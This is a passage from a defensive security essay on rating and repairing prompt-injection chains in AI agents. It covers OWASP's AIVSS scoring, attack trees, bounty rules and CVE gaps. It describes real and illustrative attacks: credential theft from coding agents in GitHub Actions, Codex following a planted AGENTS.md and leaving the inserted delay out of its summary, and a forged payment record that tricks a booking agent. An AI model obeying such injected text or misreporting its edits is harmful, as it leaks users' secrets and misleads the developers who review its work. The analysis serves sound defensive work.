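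OWASP gives the example a CVSS score of 2.1, a threat multiplier of 0.97 and no mitigation. The uplift is 7.9 × 0.65 × 0.97 = 4.98, which brings the total to 7.08, rounded to 7.1, and raises the flaw from low severity under CVSS to high.

### Problems with the AIVSS formula

Before mitigation, AIVSS is a weighted average of the CVSS score and 10. Let *k* be the factor sum divided by 10 and multiplied by the threat multiplier. The formula then becomes

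AIVSS = (1 − *k*) × CVSS + 10*k*

In OWASP's example, *k* is about 0.63, so even a flaw with a CVSS score of 0.1 would get 6.3. Any flaw that CVSS scores at 1.8 or more would be high or critical. OWASP's ten worked examples are compressed in the same way:

| Severity band | Examples by CVSS | Examples by AIVSS |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | 3 | 7 |
| High | 3 | 3 |
| Medium | 3 | 0 |
| Low | 1 | 0 |

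High scores may be appropriate for these examples, since OWASP chose them to illustrate serious risks. But a score is less useful for setting priorities if most flaws in a capable agent end up in the top two bands. OWASP says the uplift can significantly reorder findings, and that teams should prioritise by the new order. In its examples, only two findings change places. Their CVSS scores are 7.4 and 7.1, and their AIVSS scores are 9.3 and 9.4, a difference OWASP tells teams to ignore because both are critical.

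The factor sum does not show whether an agent's capabilities form an attack path. A chain needs every link, but the sum treats capabilities as interchangeable. Suppose the support assistant has a CVSS score of 2.1 and a factor sum of 6.5. Its Tools factor has a full rating because its mail tool can send messages anywhere. If data theft depends on that tool, removing it stops the chain. But if the Tools rating falls to 0 and nothing else changes, the AIVSS score only drops from 7.1 to 6.3.

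OWASP describes the uplift as specific to each vulnerability, and in its examples it sometimes scores a factor 0 because the capability doesn't matter in that scenario. This makes the score more relevant to a particular attack, but conflicts with the rating scale, which describes what the agent can do in general. Two analysts could therefore follow different parts of OWASP's guidance and reach different factor sums. OWASP also advises teams to look for risks that appear only when agents, tools and policies interact, but the formula has no separate term for such combinations.

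The formula can also be a poor guide to repairs. OWASP says that when most of a score comes from the uplift, patching the technical flaw without constraining the agent won't materially reduce AIVSS risk. That makes sense if the flaw is the model's tendency to follow injected instructions, which developers can't fully patch, but it is wrong for a chain that depends on a repairable bug, such as the one in the report script. Fixing that bug would stop the chain even if the assistant remained just as capable.

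**The method may count an agent's reach twice.** OWASP tells analysts to consider every system the compromised agent can reach when they rate the impact on subsequent systems. The factors then raise the score further for the agent's tools, changing identities and connections to other agents. In OWASP's example of tool misuse, the CVSS score includes high impact on subsequent systems because the agent is connected to internal development tools. OWASP then gives Tools and Multi-agent full ratings for much the same access.

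The effect is small in that case because the CVSS score is already 9.4, so the uplift can add at most 0.6. The uplift could matter more for a medium-severity flaw. OWASP's instruction also differs from FIRST's rule for CVSS version 3.1, which limits impact to results an attacker can confidently achieve. An agent might be able to reach a system without being able to damage it.

**The formula adds ordinal ratings, which give an order but not meaningful distances.** A rating of 1 for Persistence means more persistence than 0.5, but nobody has shown that it creates twice the risk or that a point of Persistence is as dangerous as a point of Tools. OWASP acknowledges part of this problem. It says AIVSS scores are ordinal, tells teams not to average them, and advises using severity bands instead of comparing decimals.

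That advice concerns the final scores, but by then the formula has already added the ordinal ratings. Bands also don't help near a boundary. In the goal-manipulation example, lowering one factor from 1 to 0.5 reduces the score from 7.1 to 6.7 and the severity from high to medium.

OWASP may already have overrated that example. It gives Self-modification a full rating because the assistant changes its own goal, but on its scale, that rating is only for an agent that can alter its tools or control flow, or generate and run code. An agent that can change only its prompts or settings gets 0.5, so the example should arguably be medium. OWASP is also developing a decision-tree method, SSVC, to accompany AIVSS. It wouldn't add up ratings, but analysts would still have to agree on the answers at each step of the tree.

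**Strong mitigation can reduce the result below the CVSS score.** The mitigation factor multiplies both the CVSS score and the uplift, even though OWASP calls the CVSS score the "baseline risk floor". In the tool-misuse example, strong mitigation reduces the total from 9.92 to 6.6, well below the CVSS score of 9.4. A flaw with strong mitigation can score at most 6.7, so it can't be high or critical. Partial mitigation caps the score at 8.3.

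A lower score can be reasonable if the defences work, but then the CVSS score isn't a floor. OWASP says it set the lowest mitigation factor at 0.67 because no defence can fully remove the extra risk from an agent's capabilities. That reasoning would support applying the factor only to the uplift. OWASP also says the project agreed on 0.67 provisionally during design and intends to test it against data from real deployments.

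The threat multiplier also lacks evidence. The goal-manipulation example scores 4.7 if the attack is theoretical, 7.1 if someone has demonstrated it and 7.2 if attackers are using it. OWASP argues that a demonstration is almost as serious as an attack because natural-language exploits need little technical preparation and AI can automate the rest. But Google's search of the public web found no significant use of researchers' advanced theft techniques.

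Westcott's more practical objection is that the company deploying an agent has to supply the ratings, but often only the agent's developer knows the system well enough to do so. OWASP also tells teams to reassess an agent whenever its risk may have changed. Westcott counted 555 releases of OpenAI's Codex between January 1 and mid-July 2026. If 3% of them changed the risk, a company would have had to score the same flaw about 17 times. The 3% is only an assumption, and Spektion sells a competing approach based on monitoring how software behaves. Still, repeated scoring could be too much work for a company with many agents.

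OWASP's AIVSS examples use CVSS scores for invented scenarios without CVEs, so Westcott's further claim that AIVSS needs a published CVE is too strict. A team could score an excessive permission if its analysts chose the CVSS ratings themselves.

### Attack trees for a clinical assistant

In 2024, Bahar and Wazan applied CVSS and other established scoring systems to 56 attacks on language models and found that the scores hardly differed from one attack to another. The result predates AIVSS, but it showed why scoring an attack without considering the system it targets may be unhelpful. For example, an injection that reaches a hospital's records can need the same access and effort as one that reaches only a chatbot.

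In *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break*, Nagaraja and Bahsi (2026) argue that CVSS can distinguish attacks better if analysts score the whole attack path. They studied the design of a clinical assistant that answers questions from patients and staff, retrieves health records and uses outside tools. They considered three goals for an attacker: interfering with medical procedures, stealing records and making the service unavailable.

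Each goal has an attack tree, with the goal at the top and branches showing the steps that lead to it. Some steps are alternatives, some must all succeed, and some must happen in a particular order. For example, an attacker might first gain control of what enters the prompt, by stealing a user's session or intercepting traffic, and then inject instructions.

Nagaraja and Bahsi took exploitability ratings for each step from a comparable CVE, or adapted them from a similar flaw where no close match existed. They then combined the values as follows:

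- If the attacker can choose between steps, use the highest exploitability, because the attacker will choose the easiest.
- If the attacker needs several steps, use the lowest, because the hardest step limits the attack.
- Add impact only once, when the path reaches its goal.

The third rule keeps an analyst from counting the same damage at every step. It also lets the same stolen session appear in several trees that have different final impacts.

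In a simplified example, the attacker can meet the precondition in two ways, with exploitability scores of 2.8 and 1.6. The precondition takes the higher score, 2.8. The injection that follows has an assumed score of 2.1, and the path's exploitability is the lower of the two steps' scores, 2.1. A high loss of confidentiality has an impact of 6.42 × 0.56 = 3.60, so the path scores 2.1 + 3.60 = 5.7.

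Attack-tree scoring fits the definition of a chain more closely than AIVSS does, because the score applies to a specific sequence of steps and a defence can make a particular step harder. Nagaraja and Bahsi also report that many threats to the assistant pass through a few shared points. A tree can help a team find these points even if the team doesn't trust the exact scores.

But scoring a chain by its lowest exploitability doesn't account for the number of steps. A path with ten steps gets the same score as one with two if their hardest steps are equally difficult. In the earlier planted-ticket example, the whole chain worked 16.2% of the time, but judging by the hardest step alone would give 30%. Multiplying CVSS exploitability scores wouldn't solve the problem, because they aren't probabilities.

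A more serious fault is how the method treats alternative routes. Nagaraja and Bahsi assume that the final step is complex if at least half of the ways to prepare for it are complex. They call it conservative to count a tie as complex, but this lowers the estimated risk. If there are two easy ways to prepare an attack and the company makes one of them complex, the method treats the final step as complex, even though the attacker can still use the easy route.

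With the ratings in the example defence, the final step's exploitability falls from 2.8 to 1.6. If the preparation remains at least as easy as the final step and the impact is again 3.60, the path's score drops from 6.5 to 5.3. The company would appear to have reduced the risk, even though it blocked a route the attacker doesn't need. An analyst could avoid this by scoring each route separately and reporting the highest score.

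Nagaraja and Bahsi also exclude damage that spreads beyond the clinical assistant's own systems, so their scores wouldn't capture an email worm such as Morris II. A tree can include only the steps its authors think of. A team that knew about Salesforce's list of trusted domains might not have included the possibility that one had expired.

### The chain-amplification rating in SkillVetBench

Attack trees require knowledge of a whole system, which someone reviewing a single add-on may not have. Hossain, Puppala and colleagues (2026), in *SkillVetBench*, examined agent skills, which are packages of instructions, often with scripts, that give an agent new abilities. They used a language model to read each skill and rate five properties from 0 to 3:

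- how easily outside text can change what the skill does (instruction fidelity risk, *IFR*)
- how sensitive its data is (data gravity, *DG*)
- how hard its actions are to undo (action irreversibility, *AI*)
- how far the damage could spread (blast radius, *BR*)
- how much more dangerous it becomes alongside other skills (chain amplification, *CA*)

The total score, called SARS, is

SARS = (2*IFR* + 1.5*DG* + 1.5*AI* + 2*BR* + 2*CA*) ÷ 2.7

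Dividing by 2.7 gives a scale from 0 to 10. For chain amplification, 0 means other skills add no danger and 1 means they add very little. A rating of 2 means they create a meaningful attack path, for example when one skill reads data and another can send it out. A rating of 3 is for skills that greatly increase an attacker's power, such as one that runs code that another skill can make persistent.

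Hossain and colleagues rate a skill that searches a user's mailbox and deletes messages on request. They give it 3 for instruction fidelity risk, 2 for data gravity, 3 for irreversibility, 1 for blast radius and 2 for chain amplification. The score is 19.5 ÷ 2.7, or about 7.2. With no chain amplification it would be 5.7, so the possibility of combining the skill with others moves it from medium to high.

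The rating is useful before installation, when a marketplace doesn't know which other skills a user has. But it measures the potential for a chain without identifying one. The mailbox skill gets the same score whether the agent has an unrestricted mail tool or can't send data anywhere. A company deploying the skill would still have to check the combination it uses.

Hossain and colleagues found that average chain amplification was between 1.80 and 2.19 in every category of malicious skill, compared with 1.00 for skills with no issue. The rating therefore helped to distinguish malicious skills from harmless ones, but hardly distinguished between kinds of attack. The same language model both rated the skills and decided whether they were malicious, so the relationship is weaker evidence than an independent test would be.

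SARS and CVSS often gave different results. Skills that exposed data had an average CVSS score of 1.84, which is low, but their average ratings produce a SARS score of about 5.1, which is medium. Across 1,299 evaluations, however, SARS rated fewer skills as high or critical than CVSS did (48 compared with 164). Hossain and colleagues publish both scores because a skill can contain dangerous code without giving an attacker much control over the agent, or the reverse.

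The paper reports that its system caught all 78 malicious skills in a test and wrongly flagged none of 22 harmless ones. But it also reports a precision of 0.96, which would mean about three false alarms. The system reads skills without running them, so it may miss behaviour that appears only during use.

In a comparison of four models, detection ranged from 35% with Mixtral-8x7B to 95% with Qwen2.5-32B, and average SARS scores ranged from 1.74 to 5.57, so a skill's score can depend as much on the model that rates it as on the skill. Hossain and colleagues recommend combining several models' ratings, but a simple average could hide a danger if one model found a malicious instruction and the others missed it.

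## Who handles a chain and which link to repair

The links in a chain often belong to different organisations, and each may reasonably argue that another should make the repair, so a severity score alone doesn't determine who has to act.

### Four possible owners

Suppose a researcher shows that a ticket can make the support assistant run a command through its report script. The researcher could notify at least four parties.

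| Party | What it can repair | Why it might pass the report on |
|---|---|---|
| Model maker | How often the model follows instructions in a ticket | The model only produced text, and no model resists every injection |
| Framework's developers | Default settings and checks on tool calls | The framework passed on a valid request, as they intended |
| Author of the report script | The bug that treats input as a command | The author wrote the script for trusted staff |
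| Company running the assistant | The tools and data available while the assistant reads tickets | It used the other three products as their makers supplied them |

The company is best placed to see the whole chain, but it usually can't change the model. A researcher who finds the bug in the script may not know which companies have connected the script to an agent.

Vendors' rules can add to the problem. Microsoft's Copilot bounty page tells researchers to report flaws in OpenAI's models directly to OpenAI. But OpenAI's rules on injection cover its own agents, so a report about an OpenAI model's behavior inside Copilot might not qualify. Microsoft has narrowed a similar gap for other components. ITPro's *The Microsoft bug bounty program just got a big update* reports that the company now pays for some flaws in third-party code. For its Dynamics products, Microsoft accepts flaws in third-party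 and open-source components if the researcher shows that they affect the service's security.

A report can also go to the wrong team within one company. TechRadar's *Claude can be tricked into sending your private company data to hackers* describes an injection that made Claude upload a user's private data to an attacker's account. Anthropic first classified the report as a model safety issue but later accepted that such flaws belonged in its security programme. OpenAI had earlier classified Rehberger's first report on false memories as a model safety issue too. OpenAI (2026) says its safety and security teams may now reroute reports between their two programmes.

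According to *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (2025), one reason for the confusion is that flaws in AI systems often depend on probability and fall outside traditional threat models, which makes them harder to classify, report and fix. Intigriti, a bug bounty platform, classifies them by result. An injection that makes a chatbot return another customer's order is a security flaw that CVSS can score, while a harmful or biased answer is a safety problem that it can't. This works well for a complete chain but is less helpful for an injection that nobody has yet connected to a dangerous tool.

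### What the bounty programmes accept

A bug bounty is a payment for reporting a flaw. None of the four main programmes clearly rewards an injection that only changes the model's answer, but they differ in the evidence of further harm they require.

| Company | Injection that only changes the answer | Evidence that can qualify |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Content issue, with no security rating | Theft of another user's data, or a privileged action on that user's behalf |
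| Google | Outside the AI bounty programme | A listed harm, such as a change to the victim's account or a leak of sensitive data |
| OpenAI | Excluded without demonstrable safety or abuse impact | A harmful action or data leak that the researcher can reproduce at least half the time |
| Anthropic | Model content and responses excluded | A working demonstration of a flaw, which may combine several flaws to show impact |

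Microsoft rates a qualifying injection as critical if it needs no user interaction and important if the victim has to click. EchoLeak would be critical if asking Copilot an ordinary question doesn't count as interaction. On its Microsoft 365 Copilot bounty page, Microsoft says it typically pays nothing for injections that have no security impact on anyone except the attacker.

When a Windows flaw and intended behaviour together produce a more serious kind of flaw, Microsoft rates the original flaw at the more serious level. Its AI rules don't state this explicitly, but they have a similar effect because they base an injection's rating on its security impact. This matters because many links in an injection chain are permitted functions.

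Google's AI bug bounty programme, announced in October 2025, accepts prompt injection as the means of an attack but not as the whole finding. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* reports that the programme classes prompt injections as content issues and excludes them. But the qualifying examples in OODA Loop's *Google’s AI bounty program pays bug hunters up to $30K* include an injection that makes Google Home unlock a door and one that sends a summary of someone's email to an attacker. According to SecurityWeek, changing a victim's account or data in a flagship product can earn $20,000, and stealing sensitive data can earn $15,000.

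OpenAI launched its safety bounty on March 25, 2026. Briefly's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks* gives a maximum payment of $7,500. The requirement that an attack work at least 50% of the time makes reports easier to check, but it would exclude the planted-ticket chain described earlier, which works in about one attempt in six. A better rule might accept a lower rate when an attacker can easily repeat the attack without the victim noticing.

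Anthropic's rules, published on May 7, 2026, don't mention prompt injection by name. They require one flaw per report unless the researcher needs several to show impact. Anthropic may pay $100 for a report that leads it to document a risk. It excludes the hijacking of software dependencies, and treats flaws in its GitHub Actions as "non-core" unless they affect more important systems. It also leaves some risks to users. If a user lets Claude Code edit files automatically and another program then runs an edited file, Anthropic doesn't count that as a vulnerability in Claude Code.

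Vendors have a reason to demand working demonstrations. The Next Web's *AI is flooding bug bounties* reports that Apple limited submissions in August 2026 because AI-assisted reports had overwhelmed its reviewers. But the demand also means that researchers must find a full chain before they are paid for the first link. Someone who finds an injection in a product without powerful tools may not report it, even though the vendor may add those tools later.

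### Guan's findings in three coding agents

Security researcher Aonan Guan found one chain that worked in products from three vendors. *Comment And Control Prompt Injection Credential Theft* (Guan, 2026) describes attacks on coding agents that run in GitHub Actions, a service that starts automated jobs in response to events in a code repository. These jobs often hold access keys. An outsider could write instructions in a pull request or issue that made the agent collect the keys and publish them on GitHub. Researchers at Johns Hopkins University helped Guan confirm that the method also worked on other agents.

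| Agent | Where the instructions were | What it exposed | Bounty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review | Pull request title | Anthropic access key and GitHub token | $100 |
| Google's Gemini CLI Action | Issue title and comments | Gemini access key | $1,337 |
| GitHub's Copilot Agent | Hidden comment in an issue | Four credentials, including GitHub tokens | $500 |

The first two attacks could start without any action by the victim, because a new pull request or comment triggered the agent. The Copilot attack required someone to assign the issue to the agent, but that person could not see the instructions in GitHub's normal display.

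Copilot's three extra defences removed credentials from the commands the agent ran, scanned the agent's changes for secrets and restricted its network connections. But other processes on the same machine still held the credentials, and the scanner didn't recognise them in encoded form. The agent then sent them out through GitHub, which the network rules had to allow. EchoLeak used Microsoft Teams in much the same way.

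Not every repository with one of these agents was vulnerable. Guan notes that GitHub Actions doesn't normally give secrets to jobs started by a pull request from an outsider's copy of the repository, though some projects change that setting. He demonstrated the attacks on test repositories and doesn't report thefts from real projects.

Guan reported the Claude flaw in October 2025. Anthropic rated it 9.4 out of 10 but told him it hadn't designed the tool to withstand prompt injection. Anthropic paid him $100, and rules it adopted after the payment set the same amount for reports that lead to documentation changes, but they don't prove why it chose that amount for him. GitHub first closed the Copilot report as a known issue that it couldn't reproduce. After Guan supplied evidence from the agent's code, GitHub reopened the report, called the problem an "architectural limitation" and paid him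 in March 2026.

None of the three companies issued a CVE or public advisory. *Agents hooked into GitHub can steal creds* (Lyons, 2026) quotes Guan as saying that some users had pinned their software to a vulnerable version and might never learn of the danger. The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties, then kept quiet* adds that vulnerability scanners can't flag a flaw that has no CVE. The companies didn't answer Lyons's questions, so their reasons for not issuing a CVE or advisory are unclear.

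Anthropic warned users in its documentation to run the tool only on trusted pull requests and to require approval for outside contributors. That advice addresses the right precondition, but a team that had already installed the tool would have had no particular reason to reread the documentation.

A CVE can warn users about a flaw even when no version fully removes it, though a company might argue that a CVE makes little sense in that case. That argument doesn't apply to ordinary bugs, which a new version can fix. In May 2026, ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Patches Claude Code Vulnerability That Could Bypass Sandbox Restrictions* (2026) described one such bug, which Anthropic had patched. It could let Claude Code connect to forbidden addresses, and an attacker might combine it with prompt injection to steal data. According to Guan in The Register's *Even Claude agrees*, this was the second such repair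 in five months without a CVE or advisory specific to Claude Code.

### CWE-1427 and what a CVE leaves out

The Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE) lists types of weakness rather than individual flaws. CWE-1427 covers products that build prompts from outside data in a way that leaves the model unable to tell that data from the developer's directions. GCVE's *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting* listed 19 CVEs under this category in October 2026 and marked the category itself as "incomplete".

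The category helps by giving prompt injection a standard label in vulnerability records, but "improper neutralization" wrongly suggests that developers have a reliable way to neutralise the text. The count of 19 is also a poor measure of how common injection chains are, since analysts may file some of them under another flaw in the chain.

One record in the category concerns Amazon's Strands Agents Tools. A crafted prompt could make the agent run Python code without the required human approval. Amazon fixed this in version 0.8.5. The category describes the attacker's way in, but the record's title, which begins with "Consent bypass", better describes the link that failed.

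A good CVE record lists the vulnerable versions and what to install. For example, a GitLab record from October 2026 describes an injection that could make commands run under other users' names. It lists the affected versions and three repaired ones, with a severity score of 7.3 and no known exploitation. A vendor can also warn people before a repair is ready, as in a record for the media program MoviePilot that lists every version through 3.1.5 as affected and no repaired version.

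A company can't learn from a CVE record whether it has the other links in a chain. The support company would learn from a CVE for the report script that it should update the script, but not that a stranger's ticket can reach the script. If the company let its mail tool send to any address, that choice would have no CVE, because it isn't a flaw in a published product.

A CVE can also appear months after a flaw is disclosed. According to GCVE's record, a flaw in Context7, an MCP service that supplies programming documentation to coding agents, became public on March 5, 2026, but the CVE didn't appear until August 18.

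### How much one link adds

Vendors sometimes reject a report because exploiting the flaw requires so much access that it adds little to what the attacker can already do. NVIDIA's *Mitigating Indirect AGENTS.md Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* describes one such case, about which OpenAI and NVIDIA disagreed.

An AGENTS.md file gives coding agents instructions about a software project. NVIDIA's researchers built a program that used a malicious library, then asked OpenAI's Codex to change the program's greeting. When Codex built the program, the library ran and wrote its own AGENTS.md file. Codex followed the file's instructions, inserted a five-minute delay into the program and did not mention the delay in its description of the change. The delay was a harmless stand-in for a more damaging edit.

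According to an AI-generated summary on NVIDIA's page, OpenAI concluded that the attack didn't significantly increase the risk from a compromised library. The researchers partly agree, because the attacker must already be able to run code in the build environment. They argue that the attack still matters because it turns the developer's trusted agent against the developer.

The definition of a chain helps to separate these claims. An injection adds only what it gives the attacker beyond what they already have. The malicious library could have delayed the program by itself, because the program calls the library. For that goal, the injection adds nothing, and OpenAI's position is sound.

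But the injection also put the delay in the developer's own source code, with a misleading description, so the delay would remain even if the developer later removed the library. The library might have been able to alter the source without Codex, but an edit from the agent is more likely to look like requested work. The added risk is therefore mostly that the delay is harder to notice and can outlast the library. That risk may be small when a team checks every changed line and larger when it relies on the agent's summary.

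Google (2023) used reasoning similar to OpenAI's in its earlier rules for AI products, which excluded harmful uses already possible with other tools, such as finding bugs that existing scanners could find. This is a sensible way to avoid paying for old risks presented as new ones, but it can fail when the vendor assumes the attacker has access that most attackers lack.

*Vulnerability Prioritization Is Broken*, an article by Stephens on the website of the bug bounty company HackerOne, warns about the opposite error. Stephens once found three flaws in a web application: a tool that could contact only internal machines, a leak of those machines' names and an overly powerful cloud account. He would have rated them medium, low and informational. Together they gave him credentials for the company's cloud systems. A team that repaired flaws in order of their separate scores might have left all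 three until last.

Stephens says the same can happen when an injection, an agent with too much authority and a badly isolated plugin occur together. In one year, HackerOne recorded rises of 540% in reports of prompt injection, 233% in reports of excessive agency and 212% in reports of insecure plugin design. These percentages don't show how many of the reported flaws formed chains or how often criminals used them. Stephens also claims that AI has made chaining easy, but he relies mainly on his own experience.

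HackerOne sells a service for sorting and checking vulnerability reports, and the article ends by promoting it. But the article's main argument, that a low score for each link can hide a serious path, doesn't depend on that service, and a company can look for such paths without buying anything. Stephens and OpenAI ask compatible questions. OpenAI asks what the flaw adds to the attacker's existing access, while Stephens asks what it adds once the company's other flaws have extended that access. Usually only the company that connected the parts can answer the second question.

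### Two paths through the support assistant

Suppose the support assistant can search the whole shared store and send mail to any address. It can also pass a customer's name to the report script, which has a bug that treats some names as commands. An attacker's ticket then has two paths to serious harm:

- Mail path: ticket → model follows the instructions → search returns sales contracts → mail tool sends them to the attacker
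- Script path: ticket → model follows the instructions → report script receives a hostile name → script runs it as a command

| Single repair | Mail path | Script path | Cost in function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct the script's handling of names | Open | Closed | Almost none |
| Limit searches to manuals and the sender's own records | Closed | Open | No answers based on other customers' tickets |
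| Allow mail only to the ticket's sender | Open | Open | No messages to suppliers or colleagues |
| Remove the mail tool | Closed | Open | Staff have to send the emails |
| Run the script only on an employee's request, using that employee's values | Open | Closed | Tickets can't trigger reports |
| Remove mail, the script and private searches while a ticket is in the prompt | Closed | Closed | The assistant can only draft answers from manuals |
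| Train the model to resist injection | Open, but harder to use | Open, but harder to use | Possibly some refusals of legitimate requests |

The third repair fails because the attacker is the ticket's sender. It would work better against a malicious closed ticket that the assistant retrieved for another customer, since the contracts would then go to that customer instead of the attacker, though that is still a privacy breach. Removing the mail tool is also not enough, because the attacker could receive the contracts in the ordinary reply to the ticket. Limiting the search keeps the contracts out of the prompt, so they can't leak through either the mail tool or the reply.

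To choose a combination, treat each path as a set of links:

mail path = {injection, broad search, open mail tool}

script path = {injection, script bug}

The repairs stop both attacks if they remove at least one link from each set. Injection is in both sets, but nobody can remove it reliably. Limiting the search and correcting the script together stop both attacks, and the assistant can still send mail and produce reports. The sixth repair also stops both, but it takes away much more of what the assistant can do.

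The two narrow repairs are therefore the better choice if the company knows all the paths, but it probably doesn't. If a developer later connects a refund tool, neither repair will restrict it, but a rule that removes every powerful tool while a stranger's text is in the prompt would also cover it. A company that adds tools often, or can't test each combination, has a stronger reason to adopt that rule and accept the loss of function.

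### Comparing the kinds of repair

**Fixing the bug** so that the script no longer treats names as commands prevents an attacker from exploiting it, however many tickets they send. It also protects the company if an employee or another program supplies a hostile name. But it doesn't prevent misuse of a permitted function such as the mail tool, and the company may have to wait for the script's author to make the fix.

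**Reducing an agent's authority** can protect against undiscovered bugs. OWASP's AIVSS guidance advises teams to constrain the agent when its capabilities account for most of the score. This advice fits the mail path, where the assistant can do damage through tools that work correctly.

The advice is incomplete for the script path. If the company takes the script away from the assistant but leaves the bug, anyone with an ordinary account on the machine might still exploit it. A developer might also reconnect the script later without knowing why it was disconnected. If constraining the assistant is faster than repairing the bug, the company should do that first, but it should still repair the bug.

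The repairs to the agents Guan studied show how much the method of restriction matters. According to SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection*, Anthropic blocked one command used in his demonstration. Guan says another command could get the same information, and he recommends allowing only the few tools a code reviewer needs. Google added protective instructions to Gemini's prompt but left its tools unchanged, so the repair still depends on the model following those instructions.

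In Rankiteo's *An AI agent can pass every safety check and still leak secrets*, a researcher named Meged also warns that paying a separate bounty for each bypass can hide a fault in the overall design. Anthropic repaired several bypasses in its Claude Code Action separately, and the last attack still recovered secrets through a route the earlier repairs had missed.

**Checking state in the back end** means that a tool checks important facts against the company's own records instead of relying on the model's account of them. *From Recon to Free Flights* (Amit, 2026), written for the security company Akamai, illustrates this with Varda, a fictional AI travel agent that should book a flight only after the customer has paid. The attacker learns this rule by questioning the agent, finds out what a payment record looks like and inserts a fake one into the conversation. The model takes this as proof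 of payment and calls the booking tool to issue a ticket.

The booking tool requires a transaction number, but the number alone doesn't prove that the customer paid. Amit's repair is to have the tool check that the transaction exists in the payment database. The tool should also check that the payment belongs to this customer, covers this flight and hasn't already paid for another one. Otherwise an attacker could buy a cheap ticket and reuse its transaction number for an expensive one.

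Because Akamai invented Varda, the example doesn't show how many real booking systems have this flaw. But the repair follows from the design and barely affects honest customers. It works even if the model treats the fake record as entirely genuine. In the support assistant, a similar check could confirm that an employee had really requested a report. It wouldn't stop the contract theft, because that attack doesn't depend on a false record. The company would have to write a rule about who may receive a contract before software could check for violations.

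**Training the model to resist injections** lowers the success rate of every attack path that begins with one, including paths the company hasn't found. It rarely blocks a path completely, because an attacker can keep sending tickets. The support company usually can't do this training itself, and a new version of the model may behave differently.

Training is most useful where the company has no action to block, as with the CV-scoring system described earlier. The recruiter could also read the CV before deciding.
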